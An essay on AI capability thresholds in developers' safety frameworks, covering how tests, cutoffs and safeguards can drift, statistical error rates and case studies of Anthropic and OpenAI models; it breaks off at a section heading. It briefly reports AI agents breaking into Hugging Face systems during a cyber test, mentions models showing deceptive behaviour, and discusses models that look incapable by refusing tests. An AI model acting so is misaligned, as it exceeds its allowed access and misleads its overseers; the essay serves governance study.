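# Setting capability thresholds for dangerous AI that are neither declared too early nor explained away later

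## What a capability threshold is and the two ways it can be misapplied

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer or a regulator must act. The ability might be helping someone with a science degree to make a biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer must respond with tighter security around the model, filters on what users can get from it, a delayed release or, in the extreme case, a halt to development. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first such policies in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. All three have since rewritten their policies.

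Instead of using capability thresholds, developers could wait for harm to appear or put the heaviest safeguards on every model. Waiting looks reckless given the harms in question. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and accepts that the company may need safeguards against events that have never happened. Guarding every model would take a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's strongest models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Safeguards also block honest users, including professional network defenders. Tying safeguards to ability is a compromise that lets developers test for an ability before release and leave weaker models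 alone. But the person who decides whether a model has the ability usually works for the company that wants to sell it.

### Three developers' systems in late 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists four thresholds in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that sabotage by those systems could plausibly raise the odds of a catastrophe. The fourth, the AI research threshold, covers AI that automates or greatly speeds up AI research. For each threshold, Anthropic sets out its own plans and, separately, stronger measures that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally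 make the final call. The original 2023 policy was stricter on one point, because it committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI.

OpenAI tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two levels in each. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and safeguards are then also required during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework,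 but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still sorts its tests by High and Critical.

Google DeepMind builds its system around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without extra protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that when a model reaches one, staff must argue in a safety case review that they have reduced the risk to a manageable level before an external launch. The same rule covers large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added Tracked Capability Levels, meant to catch less extreme risks sooner. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the addition but finds that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little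 external accountability. Much the same is true of the other two companies.

### From ability to safeguard

A threshold connects five things in order: an ability, an indicator, a cutoff, a declared status and a safeguard. OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 shows all five.

A threshold starts with a written description of the ability. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can, with no human involved, find unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

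A developer can't measure such an ability directly, so it needs an indicator: a test, benchmark, trial or survey that serves as evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The answers might have leaked into the training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Experts also assessed the model against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host machine. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

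The cutoff is the indicator value that counts as crossing the capability threshold. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests, but a score beyond one of them does not by itself decide whether a model has crossed, because the Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence. OpenAI cited no numerical cutoff when it announced its finding on Astra.

The declared status, or official finding, comes next. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical. This gave Astra provisional status, meaning that OpenAI treated it as over the threshold because it could not rule out the ability. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the threshold.

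OpenAI had started adding safeguards at the time of the provisional finding. It isolated its test environments, restricted network access, and paused internal work on Astra that fell short of the new security rules. For the release on 3 September, it limited access to the most advanced cyber functions and trained the model to refuse more requests. In tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

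### How a threshold weakens while its wording stays put

The sentence that defines the threshold contains only the first of the five links, so a developer can loosen any of the other four without changing that sentence.

Anthropic has published examples from its own record. Its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review of the first year under the policy. Staff had replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy, which changed the indicator. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, meaning methods for drawing out the most a model can do, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Weak elicitation lowers the score, which has the same effect as raising the cutoff. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold buffer in scaling between the tested model and the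 threshold. Anthropic judged that these departures posed minimal risk and that the new autonomy tasks were better than the old ones, and it may well have been right. But a reader who compared only the threshold definitions would not have noticed any of these departures.

A developer can also change the safeguards that a threshold requires. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard, a package of protections for models past certain thresholds, had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons advice comes from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, which theft by a few employees would hardly affect. The argument is reasonable, but the change reduced the protection required for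 crossing a threshold while leaving the thresholds' wording the same.

Whether a developer declares that a model has crossed a threshold is the hardest step to monitor, because it can depend on how much proof the decision-makers require. Since October 2024, Anthropic has required a positive case that a model is far enough from a threshold, instead of a fixed set of tests. This is stricter on paper, because whoever wants to clear the model has to make that case, but it also replaces a number with a judgment. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that ruling out its AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

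### The errors and how to count them

Set what a model can really do against what the developer declares, and four outcomes are possible.

| | Declared crossed | Declared not crossed |
|---|---|---|
| **Model has the ability** | Correct crossing | Missed crossing |
| **Model lacks the ability** | Premature misclassification | Correct clearance |

Premature misclassification means declaring a threshold crossed when the model lacks the ability. The developer pays for safeguards it does not need, users lose access, and people take the next warning less seriously.

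A missed crossing can happen in more than one way, but the table doesn't distinguish between them because it shows only one point in time. In retrospective misclassification, a model met the threshold, but the developer later records it as not having met it by changing the definition or reinterpreting the evidence. In late recognition, the definition stays the same, but the developer finds out too late that the model met it, for instance when better elicitation reveals what an older model could do all along. Better testing reduces late recognition but does little to prevent retrospective misclassification, which happens after testing has correctly shown that the model met the threshold.

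The table leaves out provisional status because assigning it doesn't assert that a model has the ability. If a developer guards a model as a precaution and later finds that the ability is absent, it has not misclassified the model. But the wording can blur the line between a precaution and a finding. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said the company was "treating" its new models as High in cybersecurity. A month later, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as "assessed at" High.

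Two rates summarize how well a procedure performs. Sensitivity is the share of models with the ability that are declared over the threshold, and specificity is the share of models without it that are declared under. Suppose five of twenty models have the ability, and a developer declares four of those five over the threshold, along with three of the other fifteen. Sensitivity is then 4/5 and specificity 12/15, both 80%. With the same tests, a lower cutoff would catch more real crossings but also produce more false ones, and a higher cutoff would do the reverse. Improving both rates at once requires better tests.

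OpenAI says that it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Recall is another name for sensitivity. Precision is the share of declared crossings that are real, here four out of seven, and it depends on how common the ability is. If only one of the twenty models had the ability, the same two 80% rates would produce on average 0.8 true crossings and 3.8 false ones, so only about one in six declared crossings would be real. So when an ability is new and rare, even a decent test will mostly declare false crossings. This doesn't prove that the test is bad or that the next declared crossing will be false.

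This arithmetic depends on knowing which row of the table a model belongs in, and nobody knows that exactly for AI models. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a success is stronger evidence than a failure. Astra broke out of the browser, which showed that it could, but if it had failed, a better-equipped tester might still have gotten it to break out. High scores can also mislead when the answers have leaked.

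### Honest revision and explaining away

Threshold definitions sometimes have to change. Anthropic's first policy would have triggered stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level first chosen, did not call for ASL-3 protections. It would have been odd to keep a threshold the company no longer believed in, but the same change would look like an excuse if it came a week after a model had passed the test.

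Three questions help tell the cases apart. Was the change announced before the results? Does it alter the status of a model already tested? Would the developer have made it if the result had gone the other way?

Outsiders can often answer the first two questions from dated documents, but the relevant date is when the developer saw the results, which may be well before it published them. The third question requires judgment. It helps to ask whether the stated reason would hold equally well after the opposite result.

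Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. Announcing the change only after missing the deadline counts against it. But it still looks like honest revision, because it did not reclassify any model and the stated reason, that rushing makes testing worse, holds whether or not anyone missed a deadline.

OpenAI's second test of Astra is a more awkward case because the change of test does badly on the first and third questions. OpenAI built the new test after seeing Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, and a poor score there would hardly have made anyone suspect leaked answers. The change was still sound, because leaks push scores up, and OpenAI published the original score along with the new results, which also showed a large gain over the earlier model. If Astra had scored poorly on the new test and OpenAI had cleared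 it on that basis, outsiders would have been right to ask for much more evidence. Bad answers to the questions shift the burden of proof onto the developer but don't settle the case. The second question probably deserves the most weight, since retrospective misclassification always involves recording a model that met the threshold as one that didn't.

Medicine has faced this problem for much longer. Blood pressure varies continuously, but doctors use a cutoff to decide who gets a diagnosis and treatment. Expert committees have moved such diagnostic cutoffs many times, so there is a record of the consequences. The comparison is limited because a medical researcher can follow thousands of patients on either side of a cutoff and count the errors, while an AI developer has a handful of models and may never learn whether some of them have the dangerous capability. Human blood pressure also means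 much the same from one decade to the next, whereas a new AI model, or a better way of using an old one, can make a recent test useless.

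## The case for fixing the line in advance and keeping to it

Writers on AI policy have defended four positions on how to define and apply thresholds. The oldest is that a developer should write down a specific threshold before seeing any results and keep to it even when a crossing looks harmless.

### If-then commitments

Supporters call such a promise an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and it will delay release or further development if it needs time to prepare them. His example is a model that could coach an amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon. The triggering capability, which he calls a tripwire, is reached when an amateur with a college education but no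 relevant expertise would have a better than 10% chance of success with the model's help, given perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer may then release the model only in a form that reliably withholds such advice from a determined user, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it, or, if it can't do these things, not keep the model at all.

The template came a year earlier, in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was then called ARC Evals. It wanted each developer to state which observations would make further scaling unsafe, which protections it needed, how it would test, whether it was prepared to pause, and how outsiders could check all this. It also asked developers not to change their policies "in a rushed or opaque way".

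One reason to fix the threshold in advance is that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on what should trigger safeguards. Someone who expects dangerous models soon will expect the commitment to bring safeguards soon, while a skeptic will expect it to require little more than some testing. But they can only make this agreement before the results come in. Once a model has reached the threshold, everyone knows how much keeping the commitment will cost and who has to pay, and the argument about the danger starts again with money at stake.

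A fixed line also helps with planning, since safeguards take time to build. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and other teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of getting the ASL-3 measures ready in time. Such hiring is hard to plan if management defines the target only once the model exists.

### Honoring a crossing that looks harmless

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the most direct case for keeping to the line in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his review of the risk report Anthropic published that August. Anthropic had reworded its threshold definitions, and Mowshowitz writes that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. If a leading developer's model technically crosses a line in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects developers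 to be sensible enough to treat an obviously risky model as over the line even when it is technically under. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what look like good decisions about what to release and when.

He still wants developers to honor thresholds when they think a crossing "should not count", "because that is what commitments are for". He argues that people rushing toward a release will rationalize. They judge a crossing to be harmless just when they most want that to be true, and a rationalization feels much like a good reason to the person making it. A developer that believes its model is dangerous will probably add safeguards with or without a threshold. The commitment only changes what happens when the developer would rather not comply, so a developer that makes exceptions in those cases might as well not have a commitment.

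Another reason to keep to the line, and probably a better one, is that tests can include a safety margin. Anthropic designed the tests in its 2023 policy to trigger somewhat below the level of ability that worried it. If the tests worked as intended, a model that had just triggered them would be "still slightly below our actual threshold of concern", and the company would pause until the safeguards were ready. A model that has just crossed the line should therefore still look harmless. If the developer continues without safeguards because the model isn't dangerous yet, it gives up the safety margin.

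Mowshowitz thinks it should be possible to loosen a rule, since otherwise nobody could risk writing a strict one. But he wants a much higher bar for loosening, especially when the decision is holding up a particular model, and a willingness to make real sacrifices "even when we now think it is dumb".

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, invites readers to imagine what people would have promised in 2020, such as a pause if an AI system showed deceptive behavior or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, so the post concludes that developers should now do whatever they would have promised then. The exercise helps show how far standards have drifted, but it is a much weaker source of obligations. Anyone who picks the 2020 conditions today already knows which ones models have met, and a real commitment gets its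 value from being made before the result is known.

### What the developer has to fix

ARC Evals (2024) wanted tests that a developer could specify in advance and score mostly objectively, leaving as little as possible to the judgment of a small group. Similarly, under British government guidance quoted in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met the threshold. Many published thresholds fall short of this standard. Pistillo cites the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's first framework. Reasonable people could interpret that phrase differently.

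To meet that standard, a developer has to settle six things before testing.

- The ability, including the baseline for comparison. How much a model "helps" depends on what people could do without it. Anthropic's 2024 policy measured help with weapons against the online resources of 2023, so that the line would not creep upward as other tools improved.
- The tasks, or at least a rule for choosing and replacing them.
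- The elicitation effort, meaning the tools, extra training, budget and number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success on every attempt at every task. With one attempt per task it will pass about 10% of the tasks. With ten independent attempts, one success being enough, it will pass about 65%. The same model is then on either side of a 50% cutoff, depending on the number of attempts.
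- The cutoff.
- The rule for uncertainty, which decides what happens when the results fit both a crossing and a clearance.
- The consequence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) notes that xAI, the developer of Grok, has quantitative thresholds but does not specify how a breach leads to mitigation. Without that last step, a threshold is just a measurement.

The rule for uncertainty is easy to overlook, but it can matter as much as the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 50% of tasks and a model passes 8 out of 20. Its score of 40% is under the line. But the developer could have written many other tasks of the same kind, and the model might have done better or worse on a different 20. The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a range around a proportion from a small sample. For an observed share p on n tasks, its two ends are

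(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.4 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 22% to 61%. The model is under the line on its score, but nobody can rule out that it would pass more than half of all such tasks.

Now suppose the model takes 100 tasks and passes 40. The score is the same, but the interval shrinks to between about 31% and 49.8%, so its upper end falls just below the 50% line. One more pass would push the upper end back over the line.

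A developer could adopt any of three rules, and each puts the working line in a different place.

| Rule for uncertainty | Passes needed to cross, out of 20 | Passes needed to cross, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed only if the whole interval is above 50% | 15 | 60 |
| Crossed if the score is at least 50% | 10 | 50 |
| Crossed unless the whole interval is below 50% | 6 | 41 |

With 20 tasks, the number of passes needed to count as a crossing ranges from 6 to 15 depending on the rule, even though the published cutoff stays at 50%. The model with 8 passes has crossed under the last rule but not under the other two. A developer that wants to avoid a crossing also has a reason to run few tasks if a crossing requires proof, because a small sample rarely proves anything, and to run many if clearance requires proof.

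The interval only covers luck in the choice of tasks. It treats them as independent draws from a larger pool, so 100 tasks that are near-copies of the original 20 would add little information. It also leaves out weak elicitation and tasks that don't resemble the real danger. The true uncertainty is therefore usually wider than the formula suggests, one reason some people would give a model provisional status in doubtful cases. A supporter of fixed lines can accept any of the three rules, as long as the developer picks one before it knows that the model passed 8 tasks.

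### Anthropic's pass mark of 2023 and its replacement

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy came close to fixing all six for one ability, a model's capacity to copy itself and survive without human help. To look for early signs of this ability, Anthropic listed five tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to write a simple program that spreads itself across unprotected machines, and another was to add a feature to a popular open-source web framework. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks.

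The policy was just as specific about effort. Testers could spend about $1,000 on computing for each attempt, which Anthropic estimated was roughly the cost of eight hours of a human expert's work. They had to use the best elicitation methods they knew and replace any task the model had memorized. Someone also had to read the records of failed attempts, in case the setup had caused the failure and not the model. If a model met the threshold and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training.

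The weakest part was the treatment of uncertainty. With five tasks, a model had to pass three to reach half. A model that passed two would have had a Wilson interval from about 12% to 77%, which gives almost no information. Anthropic relied on its safety margin instead, and described the 50% cutoff as conservative for that reason.

The line was also less firm than it looked. Anthropic called the five tasks "examples" and "placeholders" that would almost certainly change substantially. If a model met the threshold, staff would analyze whether the test had been "overly conservative". If they found that it had, and confirmed that the model was not close to the next level of risk, they could write new tests and continue. A commenter under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong copy of the company's 2024 announcement, described this as permission to "retroactively declare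 red lines green". That is fair, although the board had to approve the revised policy and Anthropic had to update the document before training could continue.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the pass mark with a checkpoint that a model would reach when it could do "a wide range" of two-to-eight-hour software tasks, with no stated share. The new AI research threshold covered a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that the effective computing power behind the best models had been growing about 35-fold a year, and it defined a dramatic speed-up as two years' growth in one, or roughly 1,000-fold. But that is a trend in the world's most capable models, which someone has to observe or project because testing a single model can't measure it.

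SaferAI, an organization that rates developers' risk management, called the new policy a step backward. It had expected the policy to become more specific as the field matured, but Anthropic had replaced measurable thresholds with descriptions and was in effect asking the public to trust it. SaferAI warned that this left Anthropic room to loosen its standards as models improved, and that competition would add to the temptation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that new laws increasingly write such frameworks into their reporting requirements. SaferAI's complaint therefore matters more now, because a regulator can hardly hold a company to something that its framework leaves open.

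A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the "if" now depended on the personal judgment of two executives instead of tests specified beforehand. Another commenter replied that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that the executives could only accept or reject a report already arguing that the model was under the line. The critic withdrew both points but maintained that the old "ifs" were at least meant to be objective. That seems right, because an outsider with the test records can check whether a model passed half its tasks much more easily than whether it is "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

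Anthropic had serious reasons for the change. It argued that tests chosen in advance can miss new risks or trigger well before the real danger. Its most accurate tests changed so often that having the board approve each one beforehand was impractical. Detailed methods, such as spending 1% of training compute on elicitation, went out of date as research moved on. The science was also too immature to determine exactly how large a safety margin should be. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the result as "more flexible and nuanced".

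Under the new policy, if staff could not make a positive case that a model was below the threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it, a point critics tended to overlook. The policy replaced the cutoff with a rule for handling uncertainty. The company reported that its models were still well short of the old thresholds, so the change did not explain away a threshold that a model had already crossed. The real drawback is that outsiders would find it harder to spot a later misclassification.

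### Objections and replies

A developer benefits from a low score on these tests, which weakens the common objection that developers will train for any test they know about. If the tasks leak into the training data, the likely result is a false alarm. It is more worrying if a developer tests half-heartedly, or tests a version of the model that refuses the tasks and therefore looks incapable. The 2023 policy dealt with refusals by requiring testers to first train the model to be as helpful as possible. It also called for practice on tasks similar but not identical to those in the test. Karnofsky notes that test designers often try to keep both tasks and solutions off the public web. A developer can keep its tasks secret and still fix the rule for choosing them, but then outsiders can't check the result unless one of them gets access.

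Tests also become outdated, as Anthropic found within a year. Supporters of a fixed line can reply that a developer can replace a test between models, as long as it chooses the replacement before seeing how the model does on it and lets the old result stand in the meantime. The developer may then spend a while guarding a model because of a test it no longer believes in. This is tolerable if it only means a few months of tighter security, but a company that stops training for that long could lose its competitive position. Strict lines are therefore easier to keep when the first consequence of crossing them is modest.

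The hardest objection to answer is that the test may measure the wrong thing. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that passing half of a set of tasks at a one-in-ten success rate is difficult to translate into a risk to society. It argues for thresholds stated as absolute risk, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI. Absolute risk is closer to what people care about, but no test can measure a probability that small. Experts would have to estimate it, and two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of ten, which would weaken the agreement between observers that a fixed line is supposed to provide.

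Karnofsky acknowledges that tests are imperfect measures of danger. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give amateurs a model and see whether they could make and release a weapon. A laboratory study with a harmless stand-in is possible but slow and expensive. Most testers in 2024 therefore used tasks that are easier than the dangerous ones, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may not be dangerous either. A cutoff on such a test will therefore tend to trigger too early, and METR worried from the start about evaluations that "constantly sound false alarms". Testing in stages helps, with a simple test first and a demanding one only for models that pass it. A continuous scale, which ARC Evals prefers, also helps because it lets people watch a model approach the line.

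Better tests can't help if the developer picked the wrong ability to test for, as Anthropic decided it had with its original self-replication threshold. The developer must then either guard against a danger it no longer believes in or change the line. Mowshowitz's higher bar allows the change, but someone still has to judge when the evidence meets it. Writing the line in advance moves most of the judgment to a time when nobody knows the result, and makes any later change more conspicuous. This helps, though less than the word "commitment" might suggest.

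Competition also makes it hard to keep to a fixed line, because a developer that pauses may hand the lead to a less careful one. METR accepted that developers could write an exception for this into their policies, but a developer that used it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Such an exception is compatible with a fixed line because the developer states the condition beforehand and has to admit to using it.

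By 2026, Karnofsky had joined Anthropic and supported replacing specific commitments with aspirational goals, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It reports that he now considers the earlier strategy a mistake. His Carnegie Endowment paper had already described the work as "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

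## The case for acting when the ability cannot be ruled out

A developer that sets a capability threshold in advance still has to decide what to do when test results don't settle whether a model has crossed it. Supporters of a precautionary rule say the developer must either show that the model lacks the dangerous ability or apply safeguards to it.

Nobody can prove outright that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but developers can test for skills that any route to the harm would require. If a model lacks one of them, the developer can clear it. If it has them all, it may still fall short of the full ability, but the developer has no good grounds left for clearing it. A developer that "cannot rule out" an ability is often in this situation, as much because its tests are limited as because its model is strong.

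Taken literally, a rule to act whenever a dangerous ability cannot be ruled out would require safeguards on every model, because no test can rule out an ability completely. The rule needs to specify how likely the ability must be before safeguards are required.

### How much doubt is enough

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. In 1975 the physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out in the *New England Journal of Medicine* how likely a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm. They extended the method in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The same reasoning applies to AI models.

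Let p be the probability that a model has the ability. Let B be the net benefit of guarding a model that has it, meaning the harm prevented minus the cost of the safeguards. Let C be the cost of guarding a model that lacks it. Compared with doing nothing, guarding the model has an expected value of

pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive when pB is larger than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

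With C = 1 and B = 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. At a probability of 10%, guarding brings an expected benefit of 2 and an expected loss of 0.9, so it is worthwhile. At 3%, the benefit is 0.6 and the loss 0.97, so guarding is not worthwhile. A developer that follows the formula will therefore guard many models that it believes are probably harmless.

B is much smaller than the damage from a catastrophe, because most models with a dangerous ability will never cause one. Suppose an unguarded model with the ability has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $210 billion in damage. The expected damage is $210 million. If safeguards cost $10 million and prevent all of it, B is $200 million, C is $10 million, and the threshold is again about 5%. But if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the expected damage is only $21 million, B falls to $11 million, and the threshold rises to 48%. Two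 honest experts could easily disagree by that much about the chance of catastrophe, and then one would act at a probability of about 5% while the other would wait for roughly even odds.

Safeguards can also fail. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2018) extends the medical formula to treatments that sometimes don't work. If the safeguards in the first example prevent only half the damage, B drops to $95 million and the threshold rises to 9.5%. Weak safeguards are therefore harder to justify on a model that may not have the dangerous ability, although their weakness may be a reason not to release the model.

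The formula can't supply any of these numbers, but it requires anyone who thinks a developer is too cautious or too relaxed to say which number is wrong.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards but said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic science background obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy already required safeguards when the company could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold.

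Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company began building the ASL-3 measures because it expected one of its next models to need them, even though it had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not. Early preparation makes precaution easier, because a developer with working safeguards doesn't have to hold a model back while it builds them. Anthropic also ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next level, ASL-4.

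The rating triggered measures against misuse and theft. To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. They target long, detailed help with making a weapon and largely ignore single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. To prevent theft, the company put in place more than 100 security controls. Two people had to approve access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which gives the company a chance to notice.

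Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. A provisional rating needs to be reversible in this way. But the announcement gave no date for a decision and didn't say what evidence would be enough. Anthropic later described its results as ambiguous.

### OpenAI's provisional High ratings

Two months later, OpenAI gave its first High rating in biology to ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run code. A model reaches High in this area if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT Agent could do this.

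The test results were mixed. The model scored below the median expert on open-ended questions about laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, gave it ten questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes, especially for people who already had laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

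OpenAI based its decision on the trend. Its previous models were already close to High, and a series of small improvements could take a model past that threshold without any one of them appearing to. This is a good reason not to compare each model only with the one before it. But *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that ChatGPT Agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests, and o3 had no High rating. If the two were about equally capable, OpenAI either should have rated o3 High as well or rated ChatGPT Agent High too early.

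The rating led OpenAI to train the system to refuse more requests and to send suspicious ones to experts for review. One staff member quoted in the business magazine Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such measures. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence. AI Lab Watch was less satisfied, because OpenAI did not say whether it had put in place the security controls for a High rating.

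The first High rating in cybersecurity followed in February 2026. OpenAI had said in December 2025 that it was planning as though each new model could reach that level. Its models' scores on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, as Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the reasoning more clearly than the biology card did. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding useful flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It assigned a test to each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

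OpenAI regarded passing its tests as necessary for High but not sufficient. One test covered only web applications, and the simulated networks in another had no defenders who might notice an intruder and respond. But the model had failed none of the tests, so OpenAI could not rule out High and treated the model as High. The company monitored use more closely and gave advanced functions only to vetted users. It also held back full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate the model at scale, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*. The model's release later led to a legal dispute.

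Chief executive Sam Altman announced the model as "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026), but the company's own documents said only that it might reach that level.

### Astra

OpenAI made a provisional finding on Astra on 7 August 2026 and a firm one on 1 September. Between those dates, it gathered a different kind of evidence from any it had for the two High ratings.

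The perfect score on ExploitBench was weak evidence on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then remembered a different known flaw and broke in with that. The result would still be useful to an attacker, but it is little evidence of how Astra would handle a flaw it had never seen. In the replacement test, built from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, Astra also found and used two others that nobody had reported before, which memory can't easily explain.

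The expert assessments produced even stronger results. OpenAI's specialists supervised Astra for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. Astra broke out of a hardened browser in 29 hours. The specialists then discovered that the browser version they had supplied lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra developed a working attack on a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

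Some results from Irregular, an outside security lab, weighed against the finding. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Those failures matter because one route to Critical requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's specialists had described success against one browser and one operating system. Irregular's results don't cancel out the specialists' successes, so the finding looks reasonable, though a strict reader of the definition could still have left Astra provisional for longer.

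The practical difference would have been small, because OpenAI had already acted on the provisional finding. Besides restricting its test environments and internal work, it started monitoring Astra's written reasoning in every task where the model acted as an agent, including during training. It also delayed Astra's release and parts of its development for several weeks. The firm finding on 1 September mostly confirmed measures already in place, and OpenAI released Astra two days later.

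Some of the delay came from a separate incident earlier in the summer, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer. It restarted the main one on 28 August, and a few smaller runs were still on hold when it declared the threshold met. It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI would have done because of the rating alone.

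### Alert thresholds

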